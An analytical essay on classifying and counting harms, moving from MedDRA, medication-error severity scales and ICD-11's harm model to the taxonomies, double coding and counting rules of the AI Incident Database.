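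MedDRA version 25.1 changed only the two lowest levels, but other editions also change the groupings above them. The newsletter RegIntelHub reports that version 29.0, released in March 2026, added one high level term and merged another. MedDRA is updated much more often than ICD-11, which adds new categories only every five years. Frequent editions let coders name a new side effect within months, but they also give analysts many more possible breaks in the data to check.

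The maintainers never delete a lowest level term. If it is vague, outdated or misspelled, they mark it "non-current" so that software stops offering it to coders but old reports stay readable. This follows the same principle as Cimino's rule of concept permanence. In version 25.1, 9,304 lowest level terms were non-current, about 11 per cent of the total. FDA guidance on searching drug labels warns that non-current terms such as "High", "Cap" and "Hot" produce false matches.

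The schedule was too slow in 2020. The edition of 1 March had no terms for COVID-19, so the maintainers issued an extra release on 19 April that included 68. O'Hare and colleagues refer to both releases as version 23.0, so an analyst needs the release date as well as the version number to know whether coders could have chosen a COVID-19 term. Some national authorities were also slow to adopt the new terms. For ordinary updates, the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) asks organisations that exchange reports to coordinate the date they switch.

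### How a new name can create a safety signal

Regulators look for side effects that people report unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the event, and b is the number that do not. c and d are the same counts for the comparison drugs. A ratio well above 1 is a safety signal, meaning a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the drug is responsible.

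MedDRA's maintainers replaced the term "inappropriate schedule of drug administration" with "inappropriate schedule of product administration". *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum* is a 2026 study of FDA reports about an injected treatment. Its researchers found the change when they checked their search terms against MedDRA version 29.0. They had listed both names, so they lost no reports.

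An analyst who searched only for the new name could find a signal where none exists. In the invented example below, people report a wrong schedule in 2 per cent of cases for both a new drug and the older drugs it competes with. All the new drug's reports date from after the name change, but four fifths of the older drugs' reports date from before it.

| Invented example | New drug | Older drugs | Reporting odds ratio |
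|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Wrong schedule, either name | 20 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Wrong schedule, new name only | 20 | 40 | 5.1 |

With the new name alone, the 95 per cent interval is about 3.0 to 8.7, so this isn't caused by small numbers. The same mistake can hide a real signal. If an older drug caused more scheduling errors, but nearly all the reports arrived before the change, a search for the new name would miss them.

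Each report in the FDA data carries the terms of the MedDRA edition in use when it was filed, so analysts have to watch for changes in terms between editions. Qin and Chen (2026), in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, analysed reports from 2014 to 2024, a period with 22 regular editions. They acknowledge as a limitation that they had no MedDRA subscription and did not systematically convert old terms to new ones.

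Moving a term can have a similar effect on broad categories. In 2016, version 19.0 added a 27th organ class, "product issues", for problems such as manufacturing faults and counterfeits. Most of the existing terms that moved there came from "general disorders and administration site conditions", according to ePharmacovigilance's blog post *With the major and complex MedDRA update (version 19.0)*. A chart of general disorders that mixed versions would show a drop even if patients reported the same problems. Toneatti and colleagues found that 38 of the 436 lowest level terms they used had changed their preferred term, organ class or both in an earlier upgrade from version 5.0 to 6.1.

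Finer categories can also hide a signal, even if no one moves or renames a term. Schroll and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Brown and colleagues, who coded the same clinical trial with 267 codes in MedDRA and 169 in COSTART, an older and smaller American vocabulary. The list of the ten most common side effects changed substantially. If 12 of 200 patients on a drug have some kind of rash, compared with 3 of 200 on a placebo, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But if coders divide the rashes evenly among three terms, each term shows 4 cases against 1, which could easily be chance.

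MedDRA's maintainers publish Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are lists of preferred terms that relate to one condition. An analyst can search for all the terms on a list at once, while the reports keep their specific codes. Maintainers of an AI incident database could do the same for a topic such as self-harm, which might appear under several categories. The lists also need version numbers, since MedDRA version 25.1 alone made 202 changes to the terms in existing queries.

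### Do coders choose the same MedDRA term?

Researchers have done surprisingly little to test whether different coders choose the same MedDRA terms, given that drug companies must use the vocabulary. Schroll and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2012 and found one study that compared independent coders. In that study, by Toneatti and colleagues, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA each coded 260 events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events, or 12 per cent. They disagreed on only about 5 per cent higher in the hierarchy, so many of the conflicting terms were closely related.

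The coders had so many terms to choose from that correcting for chance agreement would barely change the result. But the sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for the disagreement runs from about 8 to 16 per cent. A medical committee also found errors in 8 per cent of the codes that the coders had considered easy. When the coders went on to code 1,640 events, the committee judged about 10 per cent of the codes inaccurate.

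*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, a later study, reported a much higher figure from a less demanding test. An FDA reviewer checked the MedDRA codes that staff at PatientsLikeMe, an online patient network, had given to patients' own descriptions, and judged 97.09 per cent of 3,234 codes appropriate. The reviewer could see each code and only had to decide whether it was acceptable, while an independent coder would have had to choose from the whole vocabulary. Two coders can choose different terms for the same description, and a reviewer might accept both.

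The result also excludes 95 entries that the reviewer could not assess. If these count as unconfirmed, the figure falls to 94 per cent. In one of them, a patient had written "loss of blood", and the network's staff had coded rectal bleeding because the patient had clarified where the blood came from. An AI incident database can avoid such gaps by saving reporters' clarifications with their original reports.

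Consistent coding can conceal a harm. Schroll and colleagues report that a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents initially described the drug as "generally well tolerated", although patients taking it had more "emotional lability". When the FDA and independent experts examined the cases, they found that the trial had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. It had coded other patients with suicidal tendencies under aggression or worsening depression. Two coders following these conventions could have agreed on every case, and readers of the results would still have missed the danger.

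MedDRA's coding advice is meant to keep coders from guessing at intent. Under the 2011 version, coders were to record an intentional overdose as an overdose, and self-inflicted wounds as a suicide attempt only if the report clearly stated that purpose. This probably improves agreement between coders, because they only have to read what the report states. Schroll and colleagues object that it makes suicide attempts harder to find. Both concerns are reasonable, and a search list that includes overdoses and self-inflicted wounds addresses both better than asking coders to infer a motive.

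### The NCC MERP index and the AHRQ harm scale

MedDRA omits severity, so hospitals need another way to record it. For medication errors, many use an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* divides the index's nine categories into four groups. The wording for the harmful categories comes from a slightly modified version of the index quoted in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a 2026 guide to reporting such studies.

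| Category | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | No error |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | An error that reached the patient without harm | Error, no harm |
| D | An error that called for monitoring or for action to prevent harm | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that required care or a longer hospital stay | Error, harm |
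| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | Harm that required an intervention to sustain life | Error, harm |
| I | Death | Error, death |

The letters combine several questions, although they look like a single scale from harmless to fatal. Categories A to D record how far an error got, E and G how long the harm lasted, and F and H what treatment it required. A patient who permanently loses their hearing belongs in G, below a patient in H who needs resuscitation and recovers fully, but many people would consider the hearing loss worse. Weighted kappa gives the wrong penalty for disagreement between G and H unless the hospital ranks H as more severe than G.

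The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a harm scale for all kinds of patient-safety event. The scale is part of the agency's Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and reporting forms. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* used version 1.1 of the scale for events that staff at the University of Iowa's hospital reported from 2014 to 2016.

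Naming the version shows later analysts which definitions the raters had, but comparing scores across versions requires dual coding, in which at least two raters grade the same events under each version. The scores also matter outside research. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* points out that hospitals often use an event's harm score to decide how to respond to it.

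### Where severity raters disagree

Raters have to decide whether there was any harm before they can grade it, and this can be the hardest step. For the 2026 study *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewed prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm. They agreed 92.9 per cent of the time across 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.17).

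The high agreement came almost entirely from cases in which both GP reviewers found no avoidable harm. If they flagged harm equally often, the two figures imply that each flagged it in about 4 per cent of cases, and that a second reviewer would have confirmed only about one in six of the cases the first had flagged.

The GPs also disagreed with the study team in 31 per cent of 335 cases (kappa 0.37). Often the GPs recorded harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone. People coding AI incidents are likely to confuse the two in the same way. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice has failed even if the teenager ignores it, but a coder shocked by the advice may record an injury that isn't in the report. Coders could separate the two judgements more easily if they first asked whether the system failed and then asked what evidence there is of harm.

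Potential harm calls for even more judgement because raters have to imagine what would have happened. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, pharmacists in Chinese hospitals classified problems with patients' medicines. Kappa was 0.86 for whether a problem had been resolved but only 0.42 for its severity. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to problems that had not yet caused symptoms, where pharmacists had to choose between "intensified monitoring" and "permanent organ damage". These levels are adjacent on the scale, so a one-step disagreement can be serious. The study did not test this explanation by comparing agreement on actual and potential harm.

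Training can improve agreement between raters, at least within one team. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists practised rating the potential severity of children's prescribing errors on the same records and discussed their differences. Their lowest kappa was 0.76 before they began collecting data and 1.0 a year later. But the most experienced pharmacist served as the standard, so these figures measure how closely the others learned to follow that person's judgement. Another team using the same written guide might grade the errors differently.

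Studies that use the NCC MERP index often settle disagreements between raters instead of making them the main result. In the medication review study, the pharmacist who found a problem graded it, a second pharmacist reassessed the grade, and they discussed any difference. A third helped if they could not agree. This probably gives better final grades than one person's opinion, but it doesn't show how often a hospital that relies on one pharmacist would get a different grade.

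For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three specialists in newborn care independently graded errors in orders for intravenous feeding, assuming that each error had reached the child. They followed written instructions and could choose any category from C to I. The researchers accepted a grade if at least two specialists chose it. They excluded from the main analysis any error on which all three disagreed, but discussed those errors individually. Excluding them makes the remaining grades look more certain than the full set would. An AI database could instead keep such cases in the totals under "severity disputed".

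Checking a small sample takes less work. In *Prescribing errors in children*, a second pharmacist graded a random 5 per cent of patients, about 50 people in a study planned for 1,000. Only some of them will have had a prescribing error, and few of those errors will be in the most serious categories. A team that wants to know whether raters can tell permanent from temporary harm needs to deliberately select more of the serious cases.

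Coders may have to classify harm as temporary or permanent before anyone knows which it is. A scale from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which the SESAME guide also quotes, separates recovery within one month, six months and a year, and divides permanent impairment by degree. A reviewer whose records end when the patient leaves hospital has to predict the recovery, so the scale includes "unable to determine" for such cases. News reports about AI incidents usually appear within days, so coders who rely on them need that option too. They also need to date each assessment so that someone can update it later.

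Raters may also be grading different things. In the prison study, about two thirds of the 247 safety incidents had more than one outcome, such as pain and a delay in treatment. One rater might grade the worst outcome and another the incident as a whole. A severity scale needs either a rule for what to grade or a separate grade for each harm.

### ICD-11's harm, cause and mode

In 2009, WHO published a framework for an International Classification for Patient Safety, which separated incident type, contributing factors and patient outcome. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (2026) coded 1,000 incident reports with a scheme that draws on this framework and on more than 120,000 earlier reports. The researchers changed the severity grade when the written account described a harm that the original classification had missed.

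WHO's framework and AHRQ's Common Formats both influenced ICD-11, which has a three-part model for harm from medical care. Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*, explain that the coder links three kinds of code:

- the harm, which can be any injury or disease in the main chapters of ICD-11;
- the cause, which is a drug or other substance, a procedure, a device, or some other aspect of care;
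- the mode, which is the way the cause produced the harm, such as an overdose or a device that came loose.

ICD-10 could record a disease and an external cause but had no general way to link them as parts of the same event. If a patient was given two drugs and had two complications, the codes did not show which drug had caused which complication.

If a hospital pump gives a diabetic patient insulin at ten times the ordered rate and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, the harm is easy to code as 5A21, hypoglycaemia in the context of diabetes. If the coder treats the insulin as the cause, the full code could be 5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.51. PL00 means that a drug caused the harm, XM8S35 identifies the drug as a diabetes medicine, and PL13.51 gives the mode as an incorrect rate. But the coder could also treat the pump as the cause, and ICD-11 has other modes for that.

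| What the record describes | Cause the coder might choose | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The patient received too much insulin | Drug | Overdose (PL13.0) or incorrect rate (PL13.51) |
| A nurse entered the wrong rate | Device | Operator error (PL12.5) |
| The pump ran faster than its setting | Device | Functional device failure (PL12.1) |
| The pump malfunctioned and the nurse misused it | Device | Combination of operator error and device failure (PL12.6) |
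| The hospital's ordering software sent the wrong rate | Other | Problem associated with clinical software (PL14.8) |

Each list of modes belongs to one type of cause, so two coders who choose different causes will also record different modes. Both may know that a nurse entered the wrong rate, but one records "operator error" and the other "overdose". Someone who counts only overdoses will miss the first coder's cases. An AI taxonomy with the same structure would have this problem whenever a person misused a system that was also faulty. Separate yes-or-no questions about the system, its operator and the surrounding software would let coders record all the contributions they agree on.

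The model can also lose the most useful detail. In one of WHO's examples, a patient falls out of bed and breaks a hip because a nurse forgot to raise the bedrails. The cause is coded as "other healthcare-related causes" and the mode as "fall in healthcare", which leave out the bedrails. A hospital trying to prevent another fall would have to find that detail in the written record.

Coders should use the three parts together only when the record documents a causal link. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model* stresses that some adverse events happen during care without any specific link to it. If the link is clear but its mode is unknown, the coder can choose "unspecified" for the mode. *Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11* describes ICD-11's guidance for judging causation, which is more detailed than ICD-10's. An error that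 hurt nobody, such as a wrong rate that a nurse noticed in time, belongs in a separate group of codes for circumstances without injury, which keeps near misses out of the harm counts.

Southern and colleagues cite field tests by Forster and colleagues in which coders could find suitable codes for most adverse events. This measures the codes' coverage, but not whether two coders would choose the same ones. The tests also relied on a few trained coders who had helped to develop the new content, and Southern and colleagues call for trials with ordinary coders in many countries. In the Calgary trial, coders at the first hospital found less than a third of the harms that nurses identified, so new trials would need to count missed harms as well as mismatched codes.

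## The AI Incident Database: two taxonomies, double coding and the limits of a single record

The AI Incident Database lets outside groups apply their own taxonomies to the reports its editors collect, so one incident can carry several sets of labels. Hospitals and drug companies, by contrast, code with classifications that are each maintained by a single organisation. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, traces the database to a 2018 spreadsheet. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that its founders took the idea partly from cybersecurity, where a public catalogue gives every known software flaw a number so people can be sure they mean the same one.

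The database separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short account of an event, with all the reports about it attached. McGregor's total of 6,173 is a count of reports. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) put the number of incidents at more than 1,200 in October 2025.

A regulator may use the AI Incident Database to find out who was hurt, while an engineer may want to know what broke. The database's *List of taxonomies* includes one for harms, one for technical failures and one for risks, and makes each contributor responsible for its own. Using several taxonomies works because the database stores the full text of its reports. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to paraphrase or tidy a source when they add it, so a team with a new taxonomy can code old incidents from the original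 wording.

The drawback is that no new incidents are coded under a taxonomy once its contributor stops coding. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), which appears on a test version of the site, states that contributors should preferably keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents and that their definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. It does not require measuring how well coders agree.

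### What CSET counts as AI harm

The database's main harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, define AI harm by four elements, all of which must be present:

- an entity, which can be a person, a group, an organisation, a place or a thing;
- a harm that the entity experienced or could have experienced;
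- a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of the technology;
- an AI system.

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not set its brakes after maintenance. The train used AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash, so the third element is missing. A formula that many American hospitals used to estimate kidney function understated the risk to Black patients for decades. That case lacks the fourth element because CSET doesn't count a fixed statistical formula as AI. The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona has all four elements. A self-driving Uber recognised the pedestrian too late because its model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

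CSET divided harm into tangible and intangible because its annotators agreed much more about tangible harm. They were most consistent about deaths. Tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or property damage, is material, so a third party can check whether it happened. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress, usually can't be observed directly, although its consequences sometimes can.

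One incident they disagreed about involved a Scottish football club whose AI camera was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a referee's bald head. Some people would call that an inconvenience for the fans watching at home, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. The disagreement is over how much distress counts as harm, so more facts about the match would not settle it.

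For tangible harm, CSET also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that might have. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light because of the angle of the sun. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later.

Annotators do not make this distinction for intangible harm because, as Hoffmann and Frase explain, the line is harder to draw there and the reports often lack the detail to draw it. This spares annotators from guessing, but it means that a count of intangible harms includes cases where harm may not have happened, unlike a count of tangible harm events.

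CSET defines AI harm more narrowly than the database does, so some incidents in the database involve no AI harm under CSET's definition. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives totals under both definitions.

| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
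| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |

Law enforcement and education look about equally affected in the first column, but in the second, law enforcement has more than twice as many incidents as education. Comparing sectors therefore involves choosing a definition of harm, and publishing both columns makes that choice visible.

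### What changed between CSET's two editions

CSET created the first edition of its harm taxonomy in 2021 and used it to code 100 incidents. It based the second edition on about a year of annotation and discussion with other organisations, and the two editions differ so much that few of the harm counts can be transferred from the first to the second.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
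| Severity | One overall rating, from negligible to critical | No overall rating; counts of deaths and injuries |
| Harm or near miss | One question for every incident | Separate levels for tangible harm only |
| Psychological harm | A harm type | No category |
| Role of AI | No separate yes-or-no question | Separate questions about whether AI was involved and whether it can be linked to the harm |
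| Children | Age is one basis for unevenly distributed harm | A separate question about whether a minor was involved |

The totals on *CSETv0*, the AI Incident Database's page for the first edition of the taxonomy, suggest why CSET changed its approach to near misses. Annotators recorded harm in 41 incidents and a near miss in 15, but chose "unclear" for the other 44, which makes their answers a poor basis for a count.

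The severity totals are inconsistent. Annotators recorded at least one death in 8 of the 100 incidents. Under the edition's definitions, a death makes an incident severe or, if many people died, critical. Annotators rated only 6 incidents severe and 93 either lower or "unclear", which leaves at most one critical incident, so at least one fatal incident has a rating that the definitions do not allow. Software could catch this kind of error without a second coder by comparing the two fields while the annotator is still working on the incident.

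CSET dropped the severity rating in the second edition and left measuring severity for later research. The remaining injury count is a crude substitute, because annotators count a lost limb and a scraped elbow as one injury each.

The removal of psychological harm as a category matters more. Annotators had found it in 18 of the first 100 incidents, which made it the second most common type. In the second edition, they record only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech or misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase accept that psychological harm and privacy violations are also relevant. They chose the three recorded kinds because they were frequent, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess with confidence.

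That last reason resembles the trade-off in the DSM, where a criterion that is easy to check can raise agreement but leave out real cases. CSET's labels cover psychological harm only in the first edition, and that coverage ends just before chatbots came into wide use. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to code the same database with categories based largely on CSET's, has since added psychological harm.

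"Detrimental content" also isn't quite a harm. According to the definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, such content is often harmless in itself but can lead to injury, damage or loss, so an annotator can record it without finding anyone who was hurt. This probably makes the question easier to answer consistently, but a rise in the total could mean either more harmful posts or just more posts.

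Neither edition's page includes a comparability ratio, and nobody seems to have published one. Recoding the 100 incidents already coded under the first edition would have taken a modest amount of work. It would have shown, for example, how many of the 18 cases of psychological harm moved to detrimental content and how many dropped out of the harm counts.

### Two annotators and no published kappa

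Two CSET annotators independently classified every incident under the second edition. Colleagues then reviewed the labels, and a random selection went through a further quality check before publication. The first edition's page has the same description, but it refers to the second edition, so it is unclear whether two annotators also coded the first 100 incidents.

Before judging harm, annotators answered eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether the incident took place in the entertainment industry, and whether it was only a test. They then judged each element of the definition separately and could answer "maybe" when the reports were unclear. For discrimination, they could answer "yes" only if there was clear evidence, however likely discrimination seemed.

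Splitting the decision into separate questions is sensible because a disagreement about the final label can then be traced to the question that caused it. However, some of the definitions contradict themselves. One question is whether developers tested the system in operational conditions. Its definition first gives the answer as yes for a test in *controlled* conditions, then as no for the same case. The definition for tests by users in controlled conditions has a similar contradiction. Annotators could probably guess the intended meaning from the question, but two people could both follow the written definition correctly and reach opposite answers.

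Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on the definitions, examples and process reduced but did not remove the differences between annotators. The questions about the setting helped by directing annotators to the essential details. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences, which fits the argument over the football camera.

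They give no figures, so we can't tell how large the improvement was or which change produced it. Annotators also gain experience while a team rewrites its definitions. To separate the effect of experience from that of the new definitions, CSET would have needed new annotators to code the same incidents with both the old and the new definitions.

The labels needed to calculate agreement between annotators may exist, since the AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. But neither CSET nor anyone else appears to have published a kappa or alpha computed from them. This is a pity, since double coding takes much more work than the calculation. Hoffmann and Frase thank five annotators, so Krippendorff's alpha would suit the data better than Cohen's kappa. The labels would also have to date from before the peer review,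 because agreement after colleagues have corrected the differences is weak evidence about the definitions.

Such a figure would not be very precise, but it would be enough to distinguish poor agreement from good, at least for the more common harms. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels in 2024. With that many incidents, if each annotator finds a harm in 14 per cent of them and kappa is 0.50, the approximation used earlier gives a margin for kappa of about 0.18 either way.

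According to CSET's online documentation (2023, later updated), the annotation work ran from June 2022 to June 2024 and covered nearly 300 incidents before CSET discontinued it. The documentation doesn't explain why this figure is higher than 214, but some incidents may never have completed the review.

Hoffmann points out that the coded incidents were also not a random sample, so their proportions can't be taken to represent the whole database. To test a list of ways AI causes harm, she drew a new random sample of 200 incidents. A taxonomy that covers a few hundred of more than 1,200 incidents, with none added since 2024, can help researchers find and compare cases, but it can't show whether a harm is becoming more common.

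### "Known" and "potential" causes

The other long-standing taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers causes (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*). For each incident, annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), how its developers built it (such as with a transformer) and what went wrong technically (such as bias in the training data).

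News reports usually make the AI system's goal clear but seldom describe the model. Annotators therefore start with the goal and check which methods and failures others assigned to earlier incidents with the same goal. They use those earlier labels and their own expertise to infer the likely method and then the likely failure. They support each new label with passages from the reports, mark it "known" or "potential", and can explain their reasoning in a comment.

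The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known label as almost certainly correct and a potential one as probably correct. In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only potential. "Distributional bias" ranks fourth among known failures, with 39 incidents. It is listed as a potential failure in 25, and adding these moves it to second place, assuming that no incident has the label in both forms. Researchers can report both rankings to show readers how much the order depends on inference.

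This approach handles doubt better than CSET's "maybe", which records that an annotator was unsure but not which answer they thought more likely. A failure also keeps the same name at both levels of confidence, unlike COVID-19, which had a different WHO emergency code for each. However, the word "known" is too strong, because it means only that an annotator reading public reports felt nearly certain. The company that built the system may never have confirmed anything.

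Letting annotators look up earlier labels is a weakness if the aim is to measure agreement. Suppose the first annotator to code a chatbot incident wrongly blames a limited dataset. The next annotator retrieves that incident, finds the explanation plausible and reuses it. Later annotators may do the same, and they would all agree without having coded independently. A fair test would hide the earlier labels. Pittaras and McGregor suggest that later versions for research could require a minimum level of agreement between annotators, but report no agreement figure for the first 41 incidents.

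The list of labels is also open, so annotators can add a new goal, method or failure when they need one. This suits a fast-moving technology, but incidents annotated before a label existed may lack it only because it wasn't available. Anyone studying a trend in that label therefore needs to check the older incidents.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy had been used to classify 188 incidents by 2024. Many other incidents are outside its scope because they involve no technical failure, as when a deepfake tool produces a convincing fake. McGregor likewise rejected "accidents" and "failures" as names for the database's contents because they leave out harm that someone intended.

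### One incident or thousands

An editor has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins before anyone can count harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model that treated a second nationality as a warning sign, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

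All of this has one incident ID in the database, as does the football camera, so the two count equally in a chart of incidents per year. Giving every family its own record would create a worse imbalance, because the scandal would then outnumber everything else in the database. Paeth and colleagues describe this problem but don't claim to resolve it. A practical answer is to keep one record and add a field for the number of people harmed, with "unknown" as an option, so that analysts can count either incidents or victims.

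The scandal is also hard to date, because outsiders can't say exactly when the problematic parts of the model came into use or when the harm to the families ended. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, in an ongoing case, of the first documented harm. They allow the date of a lawsuit or a news report only as a fallback. This order is right for a historical record, but it affects trends. If journalists uncover in 2026 a system that has been harming people since 2021, the incident is dated to 2021, so the most recent years will tend to show too few incidents until the reporting catches up.

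Repeated failures of one product can be hard to count as separate incidents. The database has one record for a tunnel pile-up that happened after a Tesla braked suddenly, and another for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such investigations often group crashes together without the details an editor would need to separate them. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on how journalists and regulators group failures in their reports.

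Editors can treat a repeat as a variant, which Atherton and McGregor define as a distinct event with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, they recommend linking the records as related incidents instead. Editors may also create a full new incident record if grouping the events would hide differences in actors, places or historical significance.

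Two editors could easily apply these rules differently to a popular chatbot. Paeth and colleagues note that a product with millions of users can harm thousands of people even if it rarely makes things up. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers that companies update their models while keeping the brand name. "The same system" may therefore be a different model from one month to the next. Recording the version, where a source gives it, would at least let someone regroup the variants later.

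Editors can count influence campaigns at two levels. The database has a record for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the Ukrainian president's wife. The October 2026 version of the editors' guide explicitly allows editors to create one record for a campaign and another for an event within it, provided that both are well documented and useful to find separately. They should not create a record for every post or image.

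Having both records helps someone looking up cases, but anyone adding up incidents will count the smaller event twice. Under the guide, editors should link the two as related incidents, but they use the same link for events that merely share an actor or a lawsuit, so an analyst can't use it to remove the duplicates automatically. A separate "part of" link would fix this.

Some harms can't be tied to an individual event. The database includes an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended election fraud videos most often to the people already most sceptical of the result. It is hard to say who was harmed, except perhaps society. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the database includes such cases, but the 2026 guide seems stricter. Under the guide, a source that shows only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, is an "issue" until someone can identify the incidents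 behind it. If editors follow that rule, harms to society may appear to decline from late 2026.

### The 2026 inclusion test

Atherton and McGregor reduce the decision about what to include to five questions. A case has to pass all of them.

| Question | What would fail |
|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | A forecast, or general criticism of a product |
| Is there an identifiable AI system? | A program that a company merely calls "AI" |
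| Did the system help to cause the harm? | A leak of AI training data through ordinary access controls |
| Was there harm or a credible near harm? | A chatbot outage that only annoys its users |
| Is the evidence adequate? | A story whose essential facts no source supports |

An event can qualify as an incident even if the exact model is unknown and the harm is not severe. An unjustified account suspension may qualify. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court.

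The fourth question requires the most judgement, because editors must separate harm from "ordinary inconvenience". An editor who applied it strictly might now reject the football camera, which has been in the database for years. According to the AI Incident Database, whether an event is classed as an incident or an issue usually depends on whether someone alleges that it meets the stricter definition. This makes the decision easier to reproduce, since an editor can look for an allegation in the source. But harm to people who never complain, or whose complaints no newspaper prints, is less likely to count as an incident.

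The guide contains no measure of how often two editors reach the same decision. A simple test would be to give both editors the same 200 submissions, including many borderline ones, and compare their decisions. This first decision may well cause the most disagreement, as in the Swiss study of doctors' notes.

### New terms and old incidents

Besides the outside taxonomies, the database has its own tags, which editors add to four fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who or what was harmed, and which systems were involved. They usually pair a specific name with a general class, such as "Waymo LLC" with "Automated driving system developers", which makes the record both precise and comparable with others.

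The 2026 guide expands these classes, so editors can now tag the harmed interest as privacy, environmental quality, epistemic integrity (people's ability to know and check things) or information integrity (the reliability of a particular channel or set of records). The last two overlap, and an editor could justify applying either or both to the Sullivan & Cromwell motion.

The definition of an AI agent is more careful. Editors should use "AI agent systems" only when there is evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools isn't enough, and neither is a company's use of the word "agent". Editors should also describe what the system had the power to do, such as delete files or start transactions. Because the tag depends on observable conduct, changes in marketing shouldn't affect the count.

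But the guide doesn't require editors to add new system tags to old records. They may do so when the evidence is already clear, when the tag is relevant to an edit they are making anyway, or as part of a planned audit. That is reasonable for a small organisation, though it means an old incident's tags depend partly on whether someone had a reason to reopen the record.

If 60 incidents involved agents in both 2025 and 2027, but editors tagged only 15 of the earlier ones and all of the later ones, a chart would show a fourfold rise even though the number of incidents had not changed. Auditing one full year from before the new guide would be enough to estimate how many agent incidents went untagged. Until that is done, a chart of agent incidents should mark October 2026 as a break in the data.

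### When merging tags changes the counts

Atherton and McGregor write that "ontological consistency matters more than preserving every historical label". If two tags mean the same thing, editors should merge them under the better name. The merge tool replaces the retired tag with the surviving one in every incident and redirects the old page to the new one. Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface.

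The policy is clearly right for names, since keeping two spellings of a company's name splits its incidents between two pages and has no benefit. The guide warns editors not to merge a company with its product, or a parent with its subsidiary, just because their names look alike.

Classes are riskier to merge, because two terms that seem equivalent may have meant different things to the people who used them. The guide recommends "Transit systems" over "Public transit systems" when ownership is mixed or irrelevant. If the two were merged, the current tags would not show which incidents an editor had considered public. MedDRA's maintainers, by contrast, keep a retired term readable in the reports that used it.

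Merging tags can also create a false trend. Suppose 40 incidents have the tag "AI coding assistants", 25 have "code generation tools", and 5 have both. Merging the tags leaves one tag with 60 incidents. A researcher who recorded 40 in March and 60 in September would report a 50 per cent increase, although no new incident had occurred. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date they took their data. Counts can also fall, because editors may reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

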